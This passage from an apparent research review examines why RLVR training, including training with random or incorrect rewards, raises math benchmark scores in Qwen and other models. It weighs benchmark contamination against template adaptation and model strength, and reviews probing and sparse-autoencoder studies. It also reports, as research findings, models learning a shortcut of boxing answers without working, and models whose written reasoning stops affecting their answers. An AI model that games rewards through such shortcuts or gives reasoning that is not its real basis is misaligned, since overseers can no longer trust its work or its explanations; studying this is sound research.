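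With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and passed the untrained model's best reward from 16 attempts per problem. The improvement therefore went beyond choosing more reliably among answers it could already produce. With random rewards, or rewards for one of its common wrong answers, the model stayed near its starting level or made small, unstable gains. Wu and colleagues attribute these gains, which were weaker on 10-step problems than on 5-step ones, to learning the format.

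Inverting the reward made performance collapse. This is expected, because an inverted reward carries as much information as a correct one but steers the model away from the right answer. The incorrect reward that raised MATH-500 scores instead favours a particular wrong answer that the model often gives.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from contamination rather than mathematical ability, because ability should have helped on new problems too. This assumes that a model that is good at competition problems is also good at long arithmetic. The hard part of a competition problem is usually finding the method, and the numbers tend to be small. In a ten-step calculation, the method is given and the hard part is getting every digit right. Writing Python helps little with that if the model can't run the code.

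The explanations based on clipping and model strength also predict that spurious rewards will fail on this task. In Wu and colleagues' example, an answer token in a ten-step problem typically starts with a probability of about 0.5, and clipping does not favour tokens with that probability. The test shows that spurious rewards don't work on every task, but it can't show that leaks are the reason they work on MATH-500.

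The training also differed. In the RandomCalculation experiments, the model was trained on a few hundred problems like those in the test, whereas the MATH-500 gains followed training on a large, separate set of competition problems. AIME 2025 is a closer substitute for MATH-500 because it has new competition questions, and the gains there were small. But its questions are hard, so the model's most likely answer is again usually wrong.

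An easier version of RandomCalculation would be a better test. Without the chat template, the Qwen2.5 models do best on problems with about three steps. Researchers could choose a length at which the model gets 60 or 70 per cent right, then train it with random rewards on problems of that length. If it improved as much as it did on MATH-500, that would show the effect doesn't require contamination, while no improvement would make the contamination explanation much stronger.

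Wu and colleagues also used the overlap score ROUGE-L to compare the model's solutions before and after training. After random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on ten-step arithmetic, which they take as a sign that MATH-500 solutions come from memory. They also note that MATH-500 solutions changed less under random rewards than under correct ones, for which the overlap was 0.56. But the same was true of ten-step arithmetic, where the model had nothing to recall and the overlap was 0.25 under random rewards and 0.19 under correct ones. Random rewards seem to change solutions less than correct rewards do, whether or not the model has stored them.

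### Adapting to the chat template

A base model is trained on plain text, which contains few of the markers that a chat template puts around a question. Reinforcement learning may only teach the model to perform as usual when these markers are present, and any reward that keeps it writing answers in that format might be enough.

The scores fit this explanation well. With the official prompt, Shao and colleagues' model rose from 49.4 per cent to 70.8 with random rewards and 73.5 with incorrect ones. Wu and colleagues measured 72.2 per cent for the untrained model without the template. Only correct rewards, at 78.5 per cent, took the model clearly beyond what it could do before training. (The comparison combines two studies, but their starting scores with the template are within about a point of each other.)

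The instruction-trained version of the model is a useful check because it has already learned to use the template. It scored 83.6 per cent without the template and 82.2 with it, so it had almost no lost accuracy to regain. When Wu and colleagues trained it with the same rewards, its gains were marginal.

Changing the prompt can produce most of the gain without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the study by Shao and colleagues, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score rose by 19.4 points when the evaluation prompt was meaningless placeholder text from LaTeX, a typesetting system. Training with random rewards raised the score by 21.4 points.

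The template could lower scores by making stored answers harder to retrieve, and adapting to it would then restore recall. If so, the template should reduce scores by a larger proportion on leaked benchmarks than on clean ones. This can be checked in the table, which uses Wu and colleagues' averages over 16 attempts for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Benchmark | Without template (%) | With template (%) | Share of score lost |
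|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 68.5 | 48.8 | 29% |
| AMC | 49.5 | 35.3 | 29% |
| AIME 2024 | 18.3 | 11.5 | 37% |
| AIME 2025 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 49% |
| MinervaMath | 11.4 | 8.9 | 22% |
| LiveMathBench | 9.5 | 5.8 | 39% |

The loss is no larger on the benchmarks that showed signs of leaks. Scores fell by the largest proportion on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, which are newer than the model, though those scores started low and the problem sets are small. The template therefore seems to impair the model's performance in general, so adapting to it should restore more than recall.

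The template could also explain why Shao and colleagues found larger gains on the 2024 AIME exam than on the 2025 one, a difference that looked like a sign of contamination. In the table, the template lowers the model's score by about 7 points on the 2024 exam and 3 on the 2025 exam, so a model that only learned to cope with the template would gain more on the 2024 exam.

One awkward template can't be the whole cause of the gains, because *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* states that the effect of spurious rewards held across several prompts. The template also doesn't explain why random rewards would teach the model to handle it. That still requires clipping bias or some other mechanism.

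### The strength of the model

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards help models that already solve most of their training problems. They start from the reward that correct answers lose when a coin flip replaces a reliable check. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a reliable reward gives the correct answers a combined advantage of

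$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

With 12 correct answers out of 16, the average reward is 0.75, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.25, for a total of 3. With 8 correct answers the total is 4, and with 15 it is about 0.9. If coin flips determine the rewards instead, the total averages zero, so the expected loss is the whole amount. This loss is small for a model that is nearly always right, and its total also varies less from group to group.

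The formula explains why a strong model's training should be steadier, but not why the model improves. A combined advantage that averages zero doesn't favour correct answers over wrong ones. The formula is also symmetrical, since a group with 4 correct answers loses the same amount as a group with 12. Something else must push the model towards correct answers.

The experiments are more persuasive than the formula. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards and no clipping. Around step 150, its updates grew out of control and its accuracy collapsed. With clipping, the model gained about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The ordinary Llama models in Shao and colleagues' study had not benefited from random rewards.

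The gains also depended on how difficult the problems were for the model. When Chen and colleagues trained on problems from past AIME exams, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the larger QwQ-32B improved steadily early on. The performance of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for which these problems are much harder, fluctuated over 20 passes through the data without meaningful improvement.

Chen and colleagues conclude that contamination doesn't account for the gains, but their evidence supports only the narrower claim that contamination alone is not enough. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B may also be contaminated, yet it did not improve as much. It is less clear whether the gains can occur without contamination. The Qwen team also made QwQ-32B, so only the distilled Llama extends the result beyond that team's models, and Chen and colleagues say that its base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500. The base model,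 Llama3.1-8B, showed little sign of contamination in the partial-prompt test, but the teacher's solutions could have exposed the distilled model to leaked problems.

The length limit is another possible cause. Reasoning models write long solutions, and the distilled Llama had at most 8,192 tokens per answer. If it reached that limit before finishing some problems, learning to finish sooner would have raised its score.

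Wu, Wang, Zhao and He make a related argument in *Mirage or Method?* (2025), linking surprising results of this kind to how well a model already fits the task. On this view, a clean benchmark is a fair test only if the model was already fairly good at it. LiveMathBench and ten-step arithmetic don't meet that condition.

### Wrong labels that were right

Rewards based on wrong labels need a different explanation from coin-flip rewards. With wrong labels, the average update is no longer zero, because the model earns a reward whenever its answer matches the label, so training can change the model without any bias from clipping. This applies to Yan and colleagues' recall study, whose perplexity and patching comparisons used models trained on incorrect rewards.

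Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the incorrect labels that Shao and colleagues had used. In a first sample of 20 labels, 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise a right answer written in a different form. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and manual inspection to remove 16.4 per cent of the data, keeping 12,769 problems with labels that were very probably wrong.

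They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these labels. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct labels, compared with a gap of 5 points in Shao and colleagues' study. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. Most of what models learn from wrong labels may therefore be the answer format. Shao and colleagues had also suggested this, and had noted that some of the wrong answers might be variants of right ones.

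Zhu and Kang call noisy data destructive, but mainly in comparison with clean data. The model trained on wrong labels still outperformed the base model with one attempt per problem, but fell up to 6.1 points behind with several. It had become more reliable on some problems but could no longer solve others. Learning to cope with the template should help regardless of the number of attempts, so this loss suggests that training on wrong labels also narrowed the model's range of solutions.

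In another of their experiments, which is easy to confuse with coin-flip rewards, they replaced each correct answer with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 and rewarded the model for matching it. Accuracy fell well below the base model's. Coin-flip rewards don't depend on what the model writes, but rewarding it for matching a random number still favours some outputs over others, so this result is weak evidence about the gains from coin flips.

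*Checking the Checkers* provides a simple way to compare faulty rewards:

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Here $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong answers that earn a reward and $\rho^-$ is the share of right answers that don't. $J$ is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a fair coin, and theory predicts aimless drift when it is 0. The review cites an experiment by Lv and colleagues that fits this prediction, using the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B. When they flipped the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, the model still reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 per cent without flips. When they flipped half, it learned nothing. Pure noise therefore doesn't produce gains in every model, even within the Qwen family.

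### What the internal measurements can exclude

Each explanation makes predictions about the inside of the model, although none of them singles out layers 18 to 20 in advance.

| Explanation | Logit lens | Copying tuned states into the base model | Resetting tuned layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | the answer appears before any working, on leaked problems only | helps on leaked problems but not on new ones | loses leaked problems but keeps versions with new numbers |
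| Clipping bias towards code | the answer appears as the model works through the program | makes the base model write more code | makes the tuned model write less code |
| Template adaptation | the same pattern in the base model without the template | helps only when the prompt has the template | lowers accuracy only when the prompt has the template |
| Model strength | the same pattern on new problems of equal difficulty | helps on new problems that the base model often solves | affects leaked and new problems alike |

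Yan and colleagues' lens readings don't exclude any of the four explanations. They come from MATH-500 problems whose answers already appear in the question or the working, so the readings would look much the same whether the model had recalled the answer, computed it in code or recovered from an unfamiliar prompt. Patching doesn't distinguish the explanations either, because a copied state can carry a stored answer, a preference for Python or a better response to the template.

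Resetting the anchor layers also lowered accuracy on MinervaMath, which contamination can explain only if that benchmark leaked in a form the partial-prompt test misses. The result also fits poorly with the model-strength explanation, because the base model solves less than 15 per cent of MinervaMath and should gain little from spurious rewards there.

The base model scored 78 per cent on the retest, which best fits the template and strength accounts. The score could come from a more suitable prompt, or from the model already being able to solve most of these problems, though unreliably.

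The probe at layer 19 triggered on most of the wrong-to-right problems in MATH-500 but on no LiveMathBench problems, which favours recall or something close to it. If all the prompts used the same template, the template can't explain this difference. A preference for code might, if the model writes more code for MATH-500.

Nepal and colleagues found that the late-middle layers of Qwen models were already important for mathematics before reinforcement learning. Resetting layers near them could therefore undo almost any improvement in solving problems, so the location of the effect doesn't show whether the improvement came from recall or reasoning.

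Researchers could separate most of these explanations by extending the reset experiment. They would run the base, tuned and reset models on the wrong-to-right problems and on the same problems with new numbers, with and without the chat template, and count the solutions that contain code. If the reset lowered accuracy only on the original problems, recall would be the best explanation. If the drop in accuracy disappeared without the template, the layers would mainly be helping to process the prompt. If the drop matched a fall in the use of code, the layers would be controlling how the model writes its solutions.

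## Internal studies of models trained on correct rewards

Developers normally train reasoning models on correct rewards, so findings about incorrect rewards matter most if they also hold for ordinary training. Correct rewards distinguish successful attempts from failed ones, but they give a recalled answer as much credit as a reasoned one. Researchers have studied what this training changes by checking which problems a model can solve given many attempts, tracking its internal states through training, and testing whether its answers depend on its written reasoning.

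### Sharpening and pass@k

The usual measure here is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time has a pass@1 of 2 per cent and a pass@256 of 99.4 per cent. In practice, researchers don't know $p$. They sample $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate

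$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n are all wrong. If one of four attempts is correct, for example, 3 of the 6 possible pairs contain no correct attempt, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to test whether RLVR gives a model solutions it did not already have. In mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 base models of up to 32 billion parameters to versions trained on correct rewards, using the same prompt for both versions of each model. The tuned models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On MinervaMath, the largest base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

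Training can raise a model's average pass@1 while lowering its average pass@256. Suppose the base model solves one problem in 30 per cent of attempts and another in 2 per cent, and training changes these rates to 80 and 0 per cent. Average pass@1 rises from 16 to 40 per cent, but average pass@256 falls from almost 100 to 50 per cent because the tuned model never solves the second problem.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes solutions the base model could already produce more likely, and makes some rare ones disappear. This is the sharpening described earlier, applied to whole solutions. They also checked by hand whether the base models' rare successes were lucky guesses. Of the 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of its attempts, 24 had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning. So did 5 out of 6 equally hard problems from AIME 2024, leaving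 out one ambiguous case.

The hand check makes guessing unlikely, but it can't exclude recall, because a model can recall a valid worked solution. MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024 were among the benchmarks, and Qwen2.5 showed signs of having seen all three. Giving a base model 256 attempts also gives it more chances to reproduce a solution it has stored. Leaked problems probably don't explain the whole result, though, because Yue and colleagues report the same crossover on programming problems published between August 2024 and January 2025, many of which are newer than the Qwen2.5 models.

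*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) gives the best reply, arguing that a falling average can hide real gains. It tracked individual problems during ordinary RLVR and found that some the model had initially failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while a growing number of others stopped being solvable. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, but training on problems it already solved more often could lower pass@256. The paper attributes the decline to continued training on problems the model has already learned.

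Chance can distort both the first of these experiments and Yan and colleagues' sorting. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it will fail all 256 attempts about 60 per cent of the time. Without any training, it would still have a 40 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in a fresh set of 256. The second experiment is stronger because it compares scores on whole benchmarks instead of on problems chosen because the model had failed them.

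*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) questions the contrast between sharpening and new ability. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will complete all 20 about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90 per cent, the model completes the solution 12 per cent of the time. The model can now solve a problem that was out of reach just by becoming more reliable at steps it already knew.

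Later work suggests that the crossover depends on the problems. According to the theory in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), the base model must overtake the tuned one when training reduces success on a sufficiently fine spread of very hard problems, but otherwise need not. This could reconcile Yue and colleagues' results with longer training runs in which the tuned model stayed ahead. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), training helps when the model's most common answer to a problem is correct and can do harm when the correct answer is less common. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly concludes that the outcome depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task.

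The sharpening argument therefore gives the recall account only limited support. According to both, the base model already had what it needed, but pass@k can't show whether that was a stored answer, a method, or a set of steps the model could not yet combine reliably.

### What changes inside the model

Three studies tracked small models' internal states during training on correct rewards. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* found almost no change. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that new reasoning features appeared. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, found that training reorganised information the models already had.

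| Study | Models | Problems | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* | OLMo-2-1B | GSM8K | 13, from step 200 to 2,600 |
| *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* | mainly Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH, a competition-style set | 29, from step 2 to 58 |
| Nagar and Tan | two Qwen2.5 models and Llama3.2-1B, all of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters | tic-tac-toe positions | every 300 steps up to 2,240 |

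In the OLMo study, pass@1 rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent between the first and last checkpoints, and pass@256 rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent. The model did not lose solutions the way Yue and colleagues' larger models did. But pass@256 was measured on 128 problems, so the rise represents only three more problems solved (from 121 to 124). This suggests that the range of problems the model could solve did not shrink much, but it is weaker evidence that the range grew.

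To look for internal change, the researchers took problems the model had solved and planted an error in an early step by adding 3 to a number, swapping an operator or rescaling a result. They let the model continue, then trained probes to detect the error from its internal states. For the added 3, the probes' AUC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, a spread smaller than the margin of error. The spreads for the other two kinds of error were similarly small.

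A flat line could also mean that the method can't detect change, so the researchers trained probes to tell early checkpoints from late ones. The AUC was 0.93 at the token where the model gives its answer, but close to 0.5 at the intermediate steps. They conclude that RLVR changed how the model produces its answers but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

That conclusion is reasonable for this model, but the probes had little room to improve in some layers. In a follow-up with more training examples for the probes, the average AUC at layer 6 was already 0.983. The extra examples raised the AUC by about 0.10, more than twice the largest change over training in the main experiment. The model could also have become better at choosing a method without becoming better at noticing planted errors.

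The timing matters more for a comparison with spurious rewards, because the first checkpoint is at step 200 and the study can't show what happened before then. Yan and colleagues had measured their perplexity changes by step 150, and a distilled Llama model gained 11 points from random rewards within 100 steps. A similar change in OLMo could have ended before step 200.

The sample-difficulty study used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each internal state as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 24,576. Each feature ideally responds to one recognisable kind of text. The researchers gave every feature a score that is high when the feature is active on words associated with reasoning and inactive elsewhere. Thirteen features had scores near zero at the first few checkpoints and clearly positive scores by the end.

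One of the thirteen responds to the phrase that introduces the final boxed answer. Another responds to openings such as "Determine the angles", a third to "we can write" before a new equation, and a fourth to words such as "using" and "test". The study presents the thirteen as direct evidence that RLVR builds reasoning behaviour that the base model lacked.

These examples are weaker evidence than that. The first could mean only that the model learned the answer format, and the others describe how solutions are phrased. If each checkpoint wrote its own solutions, a feature could also become more active because the model more often used the phrase that activates it. Giving every checkpoint the same text would show whether the model had begun to process it differently.

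The choice of dictionary also favours features that grow during training, because the researchers trained the autoencoder on the final checkpoint and then applied it to the earlier ones. A dictionary fitted to the final model will represent that model well, but may miss features that mattered early and later faded. It would be fairer to train one dictionary on states from all the checkpoints, including the base model.

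The flat probe results in the OLMo study are compatible with the new features in the Qwen study. The OLMo study looked for better detection of arithmetic errors but found its clearest change at the answer token. Similarly, one of the clearest new features in the Qwen study is associated with introducing the answer. Neither result shows that training gave the model a new way to solve problems.

The Qwen study's results on problem difficulty also show that a large internal change is not always an improvement. Its researchers grouped the training problems by how many of eight attempts the base model got right, and trained a separate model on each group. For each group, the table gives the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks and the number of features that emerged only with that group.

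| Training problems | Average score (%) | Features unique to the group |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 30.9 | – |
| Easy: all eight attempts correct | 33.6 | 5 |
| Medium: some correct | 38.1 | 4 |
| Hard: none correct | 31.9 | 35 |

The hard problems produced by far the most new features but almost no gain, and training on single problems helps to explain why. On one hard geometry problem, the model occasionally earned a reward by writing only the answer, "40", in a box. After 58 steps of training on this problem alone, its average solution had shrunk from 511 to 46 tokens, and its MATH-500 score had fallen from 65.0 to 48.4 per cent. The answer could have come from memory, a guess or a quick calculation, but in any case the model had learned to skip its working from a correct reward.

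Not every hard problem had this effect. In ten such runs, final MATH-500 scores ranged from 48.0 to 71.4 per cent. Spurious shortcuts can therefore appear under correct rewards, depending on which attempts happen to succeed.

Tic-tac-toe allows a more controlled test because researchers can list every position and calculate the best move in each. Nagar and Tan trained their models with GRPO to choose moves, and best-move accuracy reached 27 to 76 per cent, depending on the model and setting. Without this training, the models scored at most 8 per cent even when forced to use the required format, so learning the format can't account for most of the gain.

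Nagar and Tan then examined how the models arranged the positions internally. They scored how well groups of positions separated along the main axis of a map of the model's internal states. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the score for the stage of the game (early, middle or late) rose from 274 to 2,330. The score for the strategic situation, such as having to block a winning move, rose only from 82 to 194, and the score for symmetry stayed near zero. They conclude that the models relied more on information already visible in the prompt and did not develop higher-level concepts about the game.

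Probes on the raw internal states support part of this. Before training, they could already identify whose turn it was and the stage of the game perfectly, so training could not have added that information. They could only partly identify the strategic situation and symmetry, and were no better at it after training.

But the stage of the game isn't enough to determine the best move. Two positions with five pieces each may need different moves, so a model that often finds the best one must be using something else about the board. The measurements come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, so they would miss anything it works out as it writes, as Nagar and Tan acknowledge. The study therefore shows that training did not make strategic concepts more prominent where Nagar and Tan measured, but it does not show that the model doesn't reason about strategy.

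Nagar and Tan's results also count against a simple form of memorisation. In one version of the experiment, all rotations and reflections of a position went into either the training set or the test set, so the model could not have practised a mirror image of a test position. Its accuracy still followed nearly the same curve as in the ordinary version, whereas a model that had merely stored its training positions should have done clearly worse on the new ones. Nagar and Tan take the similar curves as a sign that the models don't use symmetry. A direct test supports this, since the models chose matching moves on mirrored or rotated boards only a little over half the time.

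Finally, they tested which layers determined the move. They copied the state at the answer position from one board's run into another's, using 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves. Copying at layer 25 of 28 made the model output the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without the copy and 12 when the state came from an unrelated board. Copying at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. The middle layers had changed most during training, but the move depended on a much later layer at this position. A peak in internal change, such as the one Yan and colleagues claim at layers 21 and 22, is therefore a poor guide to which layer determines a model's answer.

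### When written reasoning affects the answer

If a model recalls its answer, its written reasoning may have no effect on that answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used two measures to test for this.

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) shows how much a model's answer depends on its working. The researchers cut the working off after each token and make the model answer at once. They then compare the probability of its original answer at that point, $p_k$, with the probability after the complete working, $p_T$:

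$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JSD}(p_k, p_T)$$

JSD here compares two distributions, each with two outcomes, the original answer or anything else. Suppose the working has four tokens and the answer's probability after each is 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The JSD between 0.2 and 0.9 is about 0.28 nats, so CIR is (0.28 + 0.28 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 0.14. If the probability were 0.9 from the first token onward, CIR would be zero, and the rest of the working would have made no difference to it.

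Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether someone else could get the answer from the model's written reasoning. The researchers delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. Each question scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't, and SR is the average. Reasoning can leave out steps and still point to one answer, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

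Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically checked tasks. Accuracy generally improved, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, so the model's answer was largely fixed before it wrote its reasoning.

| Written reasoning became more important | Written reasoning had little effect on the answer |
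|---|---|
| Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target | rotating and manipulating matrices |
| advanced geometry | counting bits and bitwise arithmetic |
| calculating powers | small Sudoku and Futoshiki grids |
| | Go problems (tsumego) and a task on binary matrices |

The geometry solutions contained slopes, line equations and intersections that led to the answer. On the matrix tasks, the model got better at giving the final matrix while its written steps shrank to a vague plan. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

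As a control, Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer directly, without writing any reasoning. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the direct version scored about 5 points higher on average. On the other tasks, the version that reasoned scored 18 points higher. This is good evidence that the low scores reflect reasoning the model doesn't need, and not just a flaw in the measures.

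Many of these puzzles have a huge number of possible versions, so stored answers are an unlikely explanation for the low CIR. The model more probably learned to do the calculation in its layers, so a low CIR is not by itself a sign of recall. Recalling a worked solution line by line could also produce a high CIR, because the model might not reach the stored answer without first writing the stored steps.

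Low scores can be avoided in RLVR. For eight tasks where CIR and SR had been near zero, Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's reasoning, leaving out the final answers. With 64 examples per run, CIR after reinforcement learning was about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR was about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Accuracy also improved. Adding CIR or SR to the reward, without using examples, had a similar effect on the reasoning and kept accuracy about the same, but it did not help with tasks the model could hardly solve to begin with.

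These measurements could help show whether training on spurious rewards made Qwen2.5-Math-7B retrieve answers directly. If it did, CIR should fall on leaked problems but not on versions with new numbers. If CIR fell on both, the model would have learned to rely less on its written reasoning in general.

### Differences between reruns

Two training runs with the same data and settings don't produce identical models. The order of the problems and the attempts the model samples can differ, and early differences affect the rest of training. A difference between a base model and one tuned version may therefore be specific to that run.

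Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in Qwen3-1.7B in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. (This is a different Chen group from the one that studied clipping.) They trained the model to call software functions, using supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They repeated each kind of training with several random seeds.

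They compared the models by which features tend to be active together. Using sparse autoencoders for layers 14 and 22, they listed the 10,000 strongest pairs of features in each model. The distance between two models is 1 minus the fraction of distinct pairs that appear in both lists. If two lists share 9,800 pairs, they contain 10,200 distinct pairs, and the distance is 1 − 9,800/10,200, or about 0.04.

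| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from base to tuned model | Tuned models further from the base than any two reruns from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

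Supervised fine-tuning has an effect clearly larger than its noise, even though two fine-tuned models differ from each other by more than half as much as either differs from the base. GRPO's tuned models are about as far from the base as they are from one another, so its effect is not clearly larger than its noise.

GRPO still made the models measurably better at their task, and a change that all the runs share could be too small to exceed the differences between them. The runs also varied in length, and one used a different reward, which widened the range between reruns. The researchers measured the models on 500 passages of general text, where a change specific to function calls might not show. They call the result a non-detection and limit it to light GRPO on a small model.

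Even a clear separation between the base model and its tuned versions is weaker evidence that training had an effect than its size suggests. Suppose a researcher compares the base model with k tuned models and finds that every tuned model is further from the base than any two tuned models are from each other. The base is then the odd one out among k + 1 models. If training made no more difference than a rerun, the base would behave like one more run, and each of the k + 1 models would have the same chance of being the odd one out. Only one model can be the odd one out at a time, so the chance that it is the base would be at most 1/(k + 1).

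With four reruns, this gives p = 1/5, whether the base is slightly further away or ten times as far. The four reruns form six pairs, but the pairs aren't independent because they share models. Reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 takes 19 reruns, all further from the base than from each other. Chen and colleagues later did 20 reruns for supervised fine-tuning, and all 20 met this condition.

This limit applies only to this test. The test treats the base model as one more run, which is a simplification because all the runs start from it. A researcher who assumes more about how runs vary can draw stronger conclusions. Chen and colleagues rely partly on the size of the effect and on its appearance in a second model.

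The evidence for the recall circuit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from a single tuned checkpoint. If resetting layers 18 to 20 makes this model lose answers, that result holds for this checkpoint regardless of what other runs show. But one checkpoint can't establish that training on spurious rewards generally changes those layers, because it doesn't show how much the pattern varies between runs. Even with two runs, the test above could not give a p-value below 1/3. Variation is a particular concern with random rewards because their effect on this model differed between seeds in Oertell and colleagues' experiments.

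Reruns alone would not show that reinforcement learning caused a pattern, because a pattern already in the base model can also repeat in every run. Chen and colleagues found that a few features received a large share of the connections in both the GRPO model and the base model. In the base model, 1 per cent of active features received 42.7 per cent of the total weight. Someone who looked only at the GRPO model might have taken this concentration for an effect of reinforcement learning. Yan and colleagues' JSD peak at layers 21 and 22 could also come from the base model.

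A more efficient design would compare correct and incorrect rewards directly. Researchers could train four models on each, then measure how much accuracy each model loses on leaked problems when they reset layers 18 to 20. If the kind of reward made no difference, all 70 ways of dividing the eight results into two groups of four would be equally likely. Every result in one group would exceed every result in the other in only two of these divisions, so a complete separation would have a probability of at most 1/35. That would be stronger evidence than eight reruns compared with the base could give, and the design would address the more relevant question of whether the effect is specific to spurious rewards. If models trained on correct rewards lost just as much accuracy, the layers would be part of what RLVR normally changes.
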